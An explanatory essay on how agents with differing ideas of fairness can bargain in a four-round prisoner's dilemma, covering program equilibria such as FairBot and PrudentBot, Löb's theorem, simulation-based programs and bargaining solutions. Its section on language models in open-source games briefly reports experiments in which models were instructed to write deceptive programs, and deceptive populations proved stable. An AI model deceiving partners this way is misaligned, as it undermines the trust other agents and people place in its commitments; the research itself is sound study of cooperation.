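# Cooperating with agents who disagree about fairness, without being exploited, in the prisoner's dilemma

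## What is the problem with agents who disagree about fairness?

Two agents can fail to make a deal that would benefit them both because they disagree about which deal is fair. Game theorists call it a bargaining problem when several agreements would leave both sides better off than no agreement, but the two sides prefer different ones. If an agent accepts any deal that is better than none, others will offer it the worst terms it will accept. But if it insists on the terms it thinks are fair, it gets nothing from partners who sincerely disagree about what is fair.

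In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) reduces the problem to an example small enough to work out by hand. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma four times, and each can read the other's source code. This lets them commit to a deal without a court or referee, and it rules out bluffing because each can tell exactly which deals the other will accept. The only problem left is that they disagree about what is fair.

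### The four-round game

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Yudkowsky uses these payoffs for a single round, with A's payoff written first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
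| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how much each player values an outcome. A player who faces a gamble cares about its average payoff, weighted by probability.

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 2 instead of 0 if B defects. The same goes for B. So both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each can keep their cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values the cap they start with at 2 and the other's cap at 3. Then keeping one's own cap is worth 2, swapping is worth 3, having both caps is worth 5 and having neither is worth 0, which are the payoffs in the table. Cooperating means giving up something worth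 2 to the giver and 3 to the receiver.

Over four rounds, the total payoffs are (12, 12) if both cooperate throughout and (8, 8) if both defect throughout. If A cooperates throughout and B defects once, A gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9 and B gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14.

Defecting in every round is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't lead ordinary self-interested players to cooperate. In the fourth and last round, neither has later rounds to consider, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so nothing they do in the third round can affect the fourth, and they defect in the third as well, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this backward induction and stresses how much it assumes about what the players know of each other's rationality. An agent that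 always defects gets at least 2 a round whatever the other does, so each can guarantee itself 8. That makes (8, 8) the no-deal outcome, the one both get if bargaining fails.

### Which deals waste nothing

An outcome is efficient if neither agent can gain unless the other loses. The Pareto frontier is the set of efficient outcomes. The outcome (8, 8) is not on it, since both agents would rather have (12, 12). Taking turns to defect, twice each, yields (10, 10), which is not efficient either.

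To find the frontier, write x for the number of rounds in which B defects and y for the number in which A does. Each defection gains the defector 2 and costs the other 3, so

- A gets 12 − 3x + 2y
- B gets 12 + 2x − 3y

Now hold A's payoff fixed and ask how B can do best. If A defects in one more round, B can defect in two thirds of a round more and leave A where it was. B gains 4/3 from its own extra defections and loses 3 from A's, so it comes out 5/3 behind. On any deal that favours B, then, A should never defect at all, and the efficient deals are these:

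| Rounds in which B defects | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 |

The deals that favour A are the mirror image. A gets more than the 8 it can secure alone only in the top two rows.

With each step down the table, A loses 3 and B gains only 2. The agents need a lottery to reach outcomes between the rows. If they play for (12, 12) with probability 2/3 and for (9, 14) with probability 1/3, A expects 11 and B expects 12⅔. Both agents must be able to see the draw, such as a coin tossed in front of them. Otherwise, A could not tell whether B defected because of the draw or by its own choice.

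With lotteries the frontier becomes a continuous line, and on the side that favours B its equation is

B's payoff = 12 + ⅔ × (12 − A's payoff).

The part of the Pareto frontier that both agents prefer to no deal runs from (8, 14⅔) through (12, 12) to (14⅔, 8), excluding the endpoints. Yudkowsky's example of a slightly different idea of fairness was (11, 13), but these payoffs can't produce it, because B gains only ⅔ when A gives up 1 from (12, 12). His argument still works with (11, 12⅔) instead.

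### Agent A and agent B

An agent's fair point is the efficient outcome that it regards as fair. Agent A's fair point is (12, 12), and Agent B's is (9, 14). In a milder version of the case, B's fair point is (11, 12⅔).

Utilities have no common unit, so the payoff table doesn't establish that 12 for A and 12 for B are equal in any sense that matters, and B may have reasons for thinking they aren't. A reader who takes the numbers at face value may well feel that A is right, because the table treats the players alike and *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) argues that in a symmetric game every impartial standard of welfare recommends doing the same. Yudkowsky deliberately leaves open whether A is right. He supposes that each agent already has some notion of a fair outcome and asks how it should deal with agents who have a different one.

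B may also be insincere. Its source code shows which deals it will accept, but not necessarily why. Someone who just wanted more for B could have built it to insist that (9, 14) is fair as firmly as a sincere agent would.

An agent is exploited when it gets less than it would at its fair point, while the other agent gets at least as much as it would at that point. By A's standard of fairness, A is exploited at (9, 14), where A gets 9 instead of 12 and B gets 14 instead of 12. A is also exploited at (11, 12), where B gets the 12 that A thinks it should have. This tie counts as exploitation because B loses nothing by insisting on other terms, although, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out, B gains nothing either. Neither agent is exploited at (8, 8), where both do badly.

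B applies the same test from its own fair point, and the deal (12, 12) looks like exploitation to B because B gets 12 instead of 14, while A gets 12 instead of 9.

This means no efficient outcome can satisfy both agents. If an efficient outcome gives A less than 12, it gives B more than 12, and A is exploited. If it gives A 12 or more, it gives B at most 12, which is less than 14, and B is exploited. Even a compromise halfway between the two fair points, at (10½, 13), leaves both agents exploited, each by its own standard.

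### The agent that accepts too much

Suppose A's program accepts any deal that gives it more than 8. Refusing such a deal would gain A nothing in that encounter, but B reads the program before making an offer. Among the deals without a lottery, the best one for B that A will still accept is (9, 14), so B offers it. With lotteries, B can offer a deal that is even better for itself, such as (8.1, 14.6).

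B has reason to offer (9, 14) whatever it considers fair, even if it would have been content with (12, 12), because A's code guarantees that the offer will succeed. Compared with no deal, (12, 12) gives each agent a gain of 4, while (9, 14) gives A a gain of 1 and B a gain of 6. Every agent that can read A's code and cares only about its own payoff will treat A this way. Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that a rational agent should refuse such a bargain, and the reason is that accepting it leads others to make similar offers.

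Splitting the difference is little better, because B gets more the further it skews its idea of fairness in its own favor. Suppose A always settles halfway between its own fair point and the one B claims. B would get 12 if it honestly agreed with A, but it gets 13 if it claims (9, 14) and 13⅓ if it claims (8, 14⅔).

### The agent that accepts too little

Suppose instead that A accepts only (12, 12). This works against a partner that is just trying to get more. The partner reads A's code, sees that (9, 14) will fail, and takes 12 rather than 8.

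It fails completely against a partner who honestly disagrees. B refuses (12, 12) for the same reason A refuses (9, 14), so both defect in all four rounds and get 8 each. This is a bargaining failure, an inefficient outcome that results from incompatible demands. The loss can be much larger than the disagreement. In the milder version of the case, the fair points differ by 1 unit for A and two thirds of a unit for B, but because neither will compromise, A ends up 4 below its own fair point and B ends up 4⅔ below its own.

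Which of the two policies is worse for A depends on its partners. Suppose they all ask for (9, 14), but some are opportunists who will settle for (12, 12), and the rest are sincere and will not. An agent that accepts anything above 8 gets 9 from all of them. An agent that insists on (12, 12) gets 12 from the opportunists and 8 from the sincere partners, so it does better on average if fewer than three quarters of its partners are sincere. If the sincere partners ask only for (11, 12⅔), this threshold falls to one half. These calculations treat the mix of partners as fixed, but A's policy affects it, because the incentive to build opportunists grows as more agents accept anything above 8.

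Agents that can read each other's code can still end up in a pointless clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give an example in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Two AI assistants have to fix a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and neither principal gets anything. Suppose each side expects the other to submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but gives way to any program that makes its demand unconditionally. The best reply to such a program is an unconditional demand, so both sides submit one and the meeting never happens. The programs can read each other, but only after their owners have submitted them, when it is too late to soften a demand. The clash comes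 from each side's wrong guess about the other's program rather than from a dispute about fairness, but the result is the same.

Agents that learn from experience, without access to each other's code, face two similar problems. Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them in a repeated game where both had to pick the same option to get any payoff. One option gave them (4, 1), which has the higher total, and the other gave them (2, 2), which is more equal. Some agents followed a single standard of fairness, while others had a set of standards and switched when they noticed that their partner was following a different one. Pairs failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But an agent that was open to both standards ended up following its partner's whenever the partner was open to only one. The game is very simple and the researchers supplied the standards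 by hand, so the results illustrate these problems more than they measure them, but they do show that both can arise without any cunning by the agents.

The same problem arises well beyond this game. DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that changing an agent's demands to reduce conflict can backfire, because higher demands make conflict more likely and lower demands make the agent easier to exploit.

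### What a better rule has to do

In his thesis, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baumann asks for agents that can resist exploitation without letting cooperation break down entirely over different notions of fairness. For A and B, this means that each should get more than 8 when B sincerely believes (9, 14) is fair. But a B that insists on (9, 14) should get no more than the 12 it could have had by agreeing with A, since otherwise it would gain by insisting.

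A's rule also has to work without testing whether B is sincere. If A were more generous to partners it judged honest, people would have an incentive to build partners that seem honest, and A would again reward skewed claims. So A has to give an honest B the same terms as a B that somebody built to be greedy, and the honest B bears part of the loss from A's caution.

If A and B both refuse to be exploited, they must also give up efficiency, because every efficient outcome leaves A or B exploited. Any deal between them must lie inside the frontier, where they lose some of the possible gains. The open question is how small that loss can be.

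## How can programs that read each other's code make a binding bargain?

In the prisoner's dilemma, A and B would each gain by breaking a deal, so agreeing to one isn't enough. People usually rely on contracts that a court will enforce or on each other's concern for reputation. Agents that can read each other's code can instead make the promise and the action the same piece of software.

### Programs instead of promises

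In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's text as input and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs as usual. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this game.

The players need no court to enforce their bargain because they have nothing left to decide once they have submitted their programs. If A's program is written to cooperate whenever B's program meets a certain condition, and B's program meets it, A's program cooperates even if A would by then prefer to defect. A player who wants to break the deal has to submit a program that breaks it, and the other player's program will read that program. In the ordinary game, a player does better by defecting because the other player's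 move doesn't depend on theirs, but in the program game it can. Backward induction no longer applies either, since neither player can reconsider before the last round.

All this assumes that the program B reads is the one A runs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that the approach has problems when agents can't fully inspect the code or when someone can modify it after the inspection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, pure program equilibria can only produce the pure equilibria of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. Smart contracts, which run on a blockchain and can't be changed after deployment, come fairly close to guaranteeing that the code read is the code run. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) models them as a way for a player to commit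 to a plan that depends on what the others do.

### Cooperating only with a copy

The simplest program that makes cooperation stick compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the idea to R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988), and call the program CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz, who described it again in 2004, noticed that two CliqueBots form an equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. (A program can refer to its own text by a standard trick called quining, so the definition isn't circular.)

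This is an equilibrium. Suppose B submits CliqueBot for the four-round game. If A submits CliqueBot too, both cooperate throughout and A gets 12. If A submits anything else, B defects in every round and A gets at most 8.

CliqueBot defects even against programs that behave exactly as it does but have different source code. If two programmers write CliqueBot with different variable names, the two programs defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out the list in advance, and it would miss every program written later. The problem is worse for A and B, because a program that contains A's fair point can't be a copy of one that contains B's.

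### FairBot

A wants to know what B's program will do, and matching its text is a poor way to find out. A's program could run B's program instead, but if B's program does the same, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on without end.

Instead of running the other program, FairBot searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. This is enough because logicians can translate claims about what a program does into claims about numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

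The outcome is much less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Both cooperating looks consistent, but so does both failing to find a proof and defecting. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it also proves P. Arithmetic therefore can't prove this statement for every P, even though its proofs are supposed to be reliable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction. Since P is then false, the statement amounts to "P is not provable", which means that arithmetic is consistent. So arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it also proves a contradiction.

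Now suppose two FairBots, possibly written in different programming languages, play each other. Let P be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and Q the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The proof follows.

1. From the code of FairBot 1, if Q is provable, then P is true. From the code of FairBot 2, if P is provable, then Q is true.
2. So if P and Q are both provable, both are true.
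3. Any proof of "P and Q" also yields a proof of P and a proof of Q. So if "P and Q" is provable, then "P and Q" is true.
4. Arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, because they use nothing but the two programs' code and elementary logic. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "P and Q".
5. So the proofs that the two programs are looking for exist. Both programs find them and both cooperate.

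Mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally possible until step 5, which rules out mutual defection. Both programs would defect only if both of their proof searches failed, and the searches can't fail if the proofs exist.

A real program can't search forever, so a practical FairBot looks only for proofs up to some length limit k. If k is too small to complete any proof, two such FairBots defect. Andrew Critch, in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and showed that the two FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. Neither program's proof has to contain an account of the other's whole search. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked a version of Critch's result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

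### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, because FairBot could defect and lose nothing. In the four-round game, it gets 12 from such a partner when it could have had 20. They point out that many things one could describe as unconditional cooperators aren't agents at all, in reply to readers who may feel that FairBot is merely being decent. For example, a cold virus "chooses" not to make its host sicker, but nobody thinks they owe the virus a trip outdoors to infect their friends.

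PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it finds proofs both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against a program that always cooperates, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The check against a third program is essential. FairBot and the unconditional cooperator both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so a program that looked only at how others treat it couldn't tell them apart. The search for the second proof also needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency,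 so PrudentBot adds it as an axiom.

No program, not even PrudentBot, is best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody could write one that cooperates with every program except X.

### Simulation with a way out

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that simulates its opponent without falling into an endless regress. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

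Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. The first program usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each level has a 5 percent chance of stopping, so the chance that the chain is still going after n levels is 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. The average chain has 20 levels, and fewer than 1 in 100 go beyond 100 levels. The program at the last level cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below, so both players always cooperate. This argument doesn't need any theorem about provability.

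The drawback is that the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. When ε is 0.05, it averages 1.9 instead of 2 in a single round against a program that always defects, and the defector averages 2 + 3ε, or 2.15. The defector would have got 3 by cooperating, so it gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is below one third.

The method also copes badly with more than two players, because each program would need to simulate all the others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that a program can't run more than one simulation when its opponents are of the same kind. With ε = 0.05 and two simulations per level, each simulation would start 1.9 more on average, so the number would grow instead of dying out. Independent simulations would be certain to end only if ε were at least one half, but then the program would cooperate outright so often that defecting against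 it would be profitable.

### From one move to a whole bargain

So far the programs have only chosen between cooperating and defecting. A bargain over four rounds needs a little more. Call the intended outcome o, and let each side's part of o be the list of moves that it has to make. In (9, 14), for example, A's part is to cooperate four times, and B's part is to cooperate three times and defect in, say, the last round. The FairBot idea then becomes the following rule:

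*Search for a proof that the other program plays its part of o against this one. If there is one, play this side's part of o. Otherwise, defect in all four rounds.*

The argument from Löb's theorem still works with "plays its part of o" in place of "cooperates", because it relies only on each program acting if it can prove that the other will. If both programs aim at (9, 14) and search far enough for a proof, A gets 9 and B gets 14. A's program cooperates in the last round even though B's defects, because that is A's part of the outcome. If an outcome needs a lottery, each part also specifies the moves for each result of the draw, and both programs read the same coin.

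Suppose that A's program aims for (12, 12) and B's for (9, 14). A makes the same moves in both deals, so the outcome depends on what A's program requires of B's. A's program searches for a proof that B's program cooperates four times. B's program never does that, since it defects either once or in every round. A false statement can't be proved, so the search fails and A's program defects in every round. B's program then can't prove that A's will cooperate, so it also defects in every round. The result is the no-deal outcome (8, 8), even though each program can read the other's code.

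A program could try several values of o instead of one, but then its author has to decide which to include. Barasz and colleagues list this as an open problem. They write that the natural versions of FairBot and PrudentBot for other games turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, and that they offer no insight into how to resolve that game.

### The folk theorem for program games

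With the same rule, programs can make many different bargains binding. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games, which is a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which programs can sustain any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Unlike the folk theorem for repeated games, this one doesn't require the players to meet again.

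Let o be any outcome that gives both players more than 8, and suppose each player submits a program that plays its part of o if it can prove that the other program will play its part, and otherwise defects throughout. If A switches to another program that still plays A's part, A gains nothing. If the new program doesn't play A's part, B's program finds no proof and defects, so A gets at most 8. The same reasoning applies to B, so neither player has a reason to switch.

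This argument works for (12, 12), where a player who deviates loses at least 4, and for (9, 14), where A would lose at least 1 and B at least 6. It also works for the wasteful (10, 10) and for (8.1, 14.6), the lopsided deal that B can force on an agent that accepts anything above 8. The no-deal outcome is an equilibrium too, because no program gets more than 8 against one that always defects.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. If playing safe is already an equilibrium of the ordinary game, as defection is here, conditional contracts can support every outcome that would be better for the players. But according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, the simulating program can't enforce everything Tennenholtz's theorem allows, even with two players.

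A and B share a reason to avoid (8, 8) and (10, 10), but they have no shared reason to prefer either (12, 12) or (9, 14) to the other. Reading each other's code makes either deal binding if both programs are written to reach it, but it doesn't determine which deal they choose. Other factors, such as which side commits first or whether the programs can renegotiate after a failure, might determine the choice if they were added to the game.

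### When the search fails

The folk theorem assumes that a program can recognise when another program will keep its side of the deal, but often it can't. Lin and colleagues point to Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly determine how every possible program behaves. So some programs would keep the deal, but the other side can't prove that they would, either at all or within its limit. FairBot defects against these programs, so bargaining fails even without any disagreement about fairness.

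What a program does after a failed search matters a great deal. CupodBot, a mirror image of FairBot that sounds more generous, cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that the other program defects. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by showing that when FairBot meets CupodBot and both have the same limit, however large, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Neither program mentions payoffs, so swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns every valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot must be the one that defects.

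In this encounter CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects, but neither can prove what the other will do. CupodBot, which cooperates by default, gets 0 and FairBot gets 5. Because two FairBots cooperate, the same symmetry implies that two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other. The safe response for a bargaining program is therefore to fall back on no deal when it can't prove that the other program will keep its promise.

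When FairBot faces a program that never halts, its proof search still ends at its limit, and it then defects. A program that simulates its opponent has to stop the simulation after some time, and it may cut off a slow partner that would have cooperated.

These difficulties have shown up in practice. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 open tournament for arbitrary programs that could read each other's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Barasz and colleagues assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly enormous computations in their theorems, and they claim to have shown only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

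### Language models that read and write the programs

Large language models offer a rougher way to predict what a program will do, by reading its code and making a judgement without proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested these judgements by asking models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names so that the models could not rely on those clues. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when every name in the code was a meaningless string. This is impressive, but an agent that misjudges one partner in eight cannot match FairBot's guarantee. The test also asked only about an unusually trusting partner, and nobody had written the strategies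 to mislead a reader.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs themselves. In each of ten stages, two agents saw each other's code from the previous stage and then wrote programs that played ten rounds against each other. The researchers ran this ten times for each pairing of three types of agent. They told one type only to maximise its score, a cooperative type to do so without deception or exploitation, and a deceptive type to deceive where it helped. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they shifted towards variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move and doesn't require reading code. When the researchers used the average scores to simulate evolution, populations of the cooperative type and of the deceptive type were both stable. Repeated play therefore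 largely replaced the code-reading that the theory relies on, and it didn't reliably favour honest programs.

Lin and colleagues had o4-mini write and revise programs in response to a partner's code. In three simple coordination games, the programs found the best joint outcome almost at once, but both players always received the same payoff in these games, so they had nothing to bargain over. In a more complicated foraging task, the programs' performance was unstable.

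*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested something closer to a graded version of CliqueBot. It gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a score for how similar the other player was to them. Without the score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. The models received a number rather than code, and three of the nine cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a score existed but was unavailable. This makes it doubtful that they were all reasoning about what the other player would do.

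Glass used strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. A language model read both players' strategies and worked out whether the first player's strategy required it to split 60 units equally with the other player or keep them all. "Mirror", which shares with those who would share with it, won a tournament of nine strategies with a score of 59.1. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping everything came last with 40.4. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions, and two other models agreed with it on 79 and 78 of them.

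When Mirror plays against a copy of itself, its rule is consistent with both players sharing and with both taking everything. FairBot has the same problem, but here no theorem determines the outcome. The judge chose sharing, but a less charitable judge could have read the same two texts and had both players take everything. Glass attributes the result to the judge rather than to the strategy.

The tournament also contained a small version of A and B's dispute. One strategy refused to share with anyone who shares with takers, so it took from unconditional sharers. Another refused to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Although the two could read each other's code accurately, each took everything from the other, because each penalised conduct that the other's rule required. In simulated evolution under strong selection, about 80 percent of starting populations ended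 with the first strategy surviving and the second nearly extinct, and the rest ended the other way round. Which norm won depended mostly on how common each was at the start.

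## Why would reasonable agents disagree about what is fair?

Reasonable agents can disagree about what is fair because the payoffs don't determine how to weigh one agent's gain against the other's. Even agents who agree about that may hold different principles for dividing the gains. If A and B knew which deal was fair, their programmers could write it into both programs and avoid the dispute.

### Utilities have no common scale

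Utilities describe only what an agent would choose. Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem* that if utilities u describe an agent's preferences, then au + b describes them equally well, for any positive a and any b. Suppose we double all of B's payoffs. B still prefers the same deals and takes the same gambles, but the deal's payoffs change from (12, 12) to (12, 24), and the payoffs without a deal from (8, 8) to (8, 16). The deal itself is the same, so the equal payoffs of 12 didn't show that both agents benefited equally.

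Yudkowsky concedes that there is no canonical way to split utilities evenly, so he leaves open what counts as fair. He hopes that working out how to use a fair outcome will help to define one.

The added constant b drops out when we count gains over no deal, but the multiplier a remains, and it lets B honestly defend its fair point. If B believes that one unit of A's utility is worth six of its own, then at (9, 14) A's gain of 1 over no deal equals B's gain of 6. For the milder fair point, (11, 12⅔), B only has to believe that one unit of A's utility is worth slightly more than one and a half of its own. A can't refute either belief from the payoff table, because the table describes the same choices at any exchange rate.

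The economist John Harsanyi thought that sceptics exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's utilities. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, who makes such a comparison by asking which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi supposes that a person's utility depends on their circumstances and psychological characteristics, through laws that are the same for everyone. We know these laws poorly, so we will make mistakes, but that doesn't make the comparisons meaningless. He admits that they get harder across cultures, and are perhaps impossible when people claim great enjoyment from an esoteric form of art that the observer doesn't enjoy.

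His argument depends on a psychology that both sides share. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post says that people get by because their utility functions are similar and they often use money as a stand-in for utility. Two programs might not share any of these things.

### Four standard answers

A and B get payoffs of a and b from a deal, and p and q from no deal. The bargaining literature has four standard rules for choosing one of the efficient deals that leave neither agent worse off than no deal.

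The **utilitarian** solution maximizes a + b. Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) is a classic defence of adding up utilities. In a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, he imagines a person with an equal chance of being put in anyone's place. He argues that this person, if rational, will want the highest average utility, which for a fixed number of people means the highest total.

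The **Nash** solution makes the product of the gains, (a − p) × (b − q), as large as possible. Nash derived it from conditions that he thought any solution should meet:

- The deal is efficient.
- The choice of units makes no difference.
- If some choice of units makes the problem symmetric, the agents get equal amounts in those units.
- If the agents would choose a deal from a large set, they still choose it when some of the other deals become unavailable.

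Only the largest product meets all four. Doubling B's payoffs doubles every product, so the same deal stays on top.

Critics have mostly objected to the last condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Nash himself later expressed misgivings about it. Luce and Raiffa argued in 1957 that if the deals that disappear are mostly ones that favoured a particular agent, the choice perhaps ought to change.

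The **Kalai–Smorodinsky** solution does respond to such changes. Let M be the most that A could gain over no deal without leaving B worse off than no deal, and let N be the same for B. The solution is the efficient deal at which (a − p)/M = (b − q)/N, so each agent gets the same fraction of its best possible gain. Kalai and Smorodinsky show in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) that only this solution meets their four axioms. They replace independence with monotonicity, which roughly means that an agent shouldn't get less because better options have opened up for it.

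The **egalitarian** solution gives both agents the same gain, so a − p = b − q. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, names Ehud Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) as the leading work on this solution.

Rachmilevitch points out that the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions require comparable utilities, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't. In the four-round game, with the payoffs as they stand, all four solutions give (12, 12). The total, which the utilitarian solution maximizes, is 24, compared with 23 for (9, 14). The product of gains, which the Nash solution maximizes, is 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 1 × 6 = 6. Each agent's best possible gain is 6⅔, so the equal fractions required by Kalai–Smorodinsky and the equal gains required by the egalitarian solution both give each agent a gain of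 4.

If B's payoffs are doubled again, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't change. The utilitarian solution moves to the deal that was worth (8, 14⅔) before the doubling, where A gains nothing, because B now appears to get more out of each concession than A loses. The egalitarian solution moves in A's favor, to the deal that was worth (13, 10½), because B now appears to gain too much. So a utilitarian and an egalitarian who agree that B's payoffs deserve more weight will disagree about which agent should benefit.

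### The answers separate when the game is asymmetric

Suppose B now gets only 1 a round from mutual defection, perhaps because of a fine on B alone, and nothing else changes. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since B gets 1 by defecting against a defector and 0 by cooperating. But the outcome without a deal is now worth (8, 4).

The efficient deals are the same as before, because none of them involves mutual defection. Those that favour A lie on the line b = 30 − 1.5a. Here is the arithmetic for the four solutions.

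- **Utilitarian.** Any move along the frontier away from (12, 12) costs one agent 3 for every 2 that the other gains. The total is highest at (12, 12).
- **Nash.** The product is (a − 8)(b − 4) = (a − 8)(26 − 1.5a). This is zero at a = 8 and at a = 17⅓ and peaks halfway between them, at a = 12⅔, so b = 11. The product is 32⅔, just above the 32 at (12, 12).
- **Kalai–Smorodinsky.** A could gain at most 17⅓ − 8 = 9⅓, and B at most 14⅔ − 4 = 10⅔, a ratio of 7 to 8. Call the gains 7t and 8t. Then 4 + 8t = 30 − 1.5(8 + 7t), so t is about 0.757 and the deal is about (13.3, 10.1).
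- **Egalitarian.** If both gain g, then 4 + g = 30 − 1.5(8 + g), so g = 5.6 and the deal is (13.6, 9.6).

| Solution | Deal | A's gain over no deal | B's gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (12, 12) | 4 | 8 |
| Nash | (12⅔, 11) | 4⅔ | 7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (13.3, 10.1) | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Egalitarian | (13.6, 9.6) | 5.6 | 5.6 |

B can say that both agents will cooperate in every round, so nobody will ever pay the fine, and it would be odd for B to lose out because of it. A can reply that B gets twice as much out of (12, 12) as A does and should share some of the difference. Neither has misunderstood the game. They disagree about whether a weak fallback should count against the agent that has it. (If it should, agents also have a motive to worsen each other's fallback, which is where threats come in.)

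The dispute between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions is over the independence condition. To apply Nash's proof to this game, we measure A's gains in units of 4⅔ and B's in units of 7, so that Nash's solution becomes (1, 1). The gains from any available deal then add up to at most 2. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the problem would be symmetric, and the agents would have to choose (1, 1). Some of those pairs aren't available, but under the independence condition, removing them doesn't change the agents' choice.

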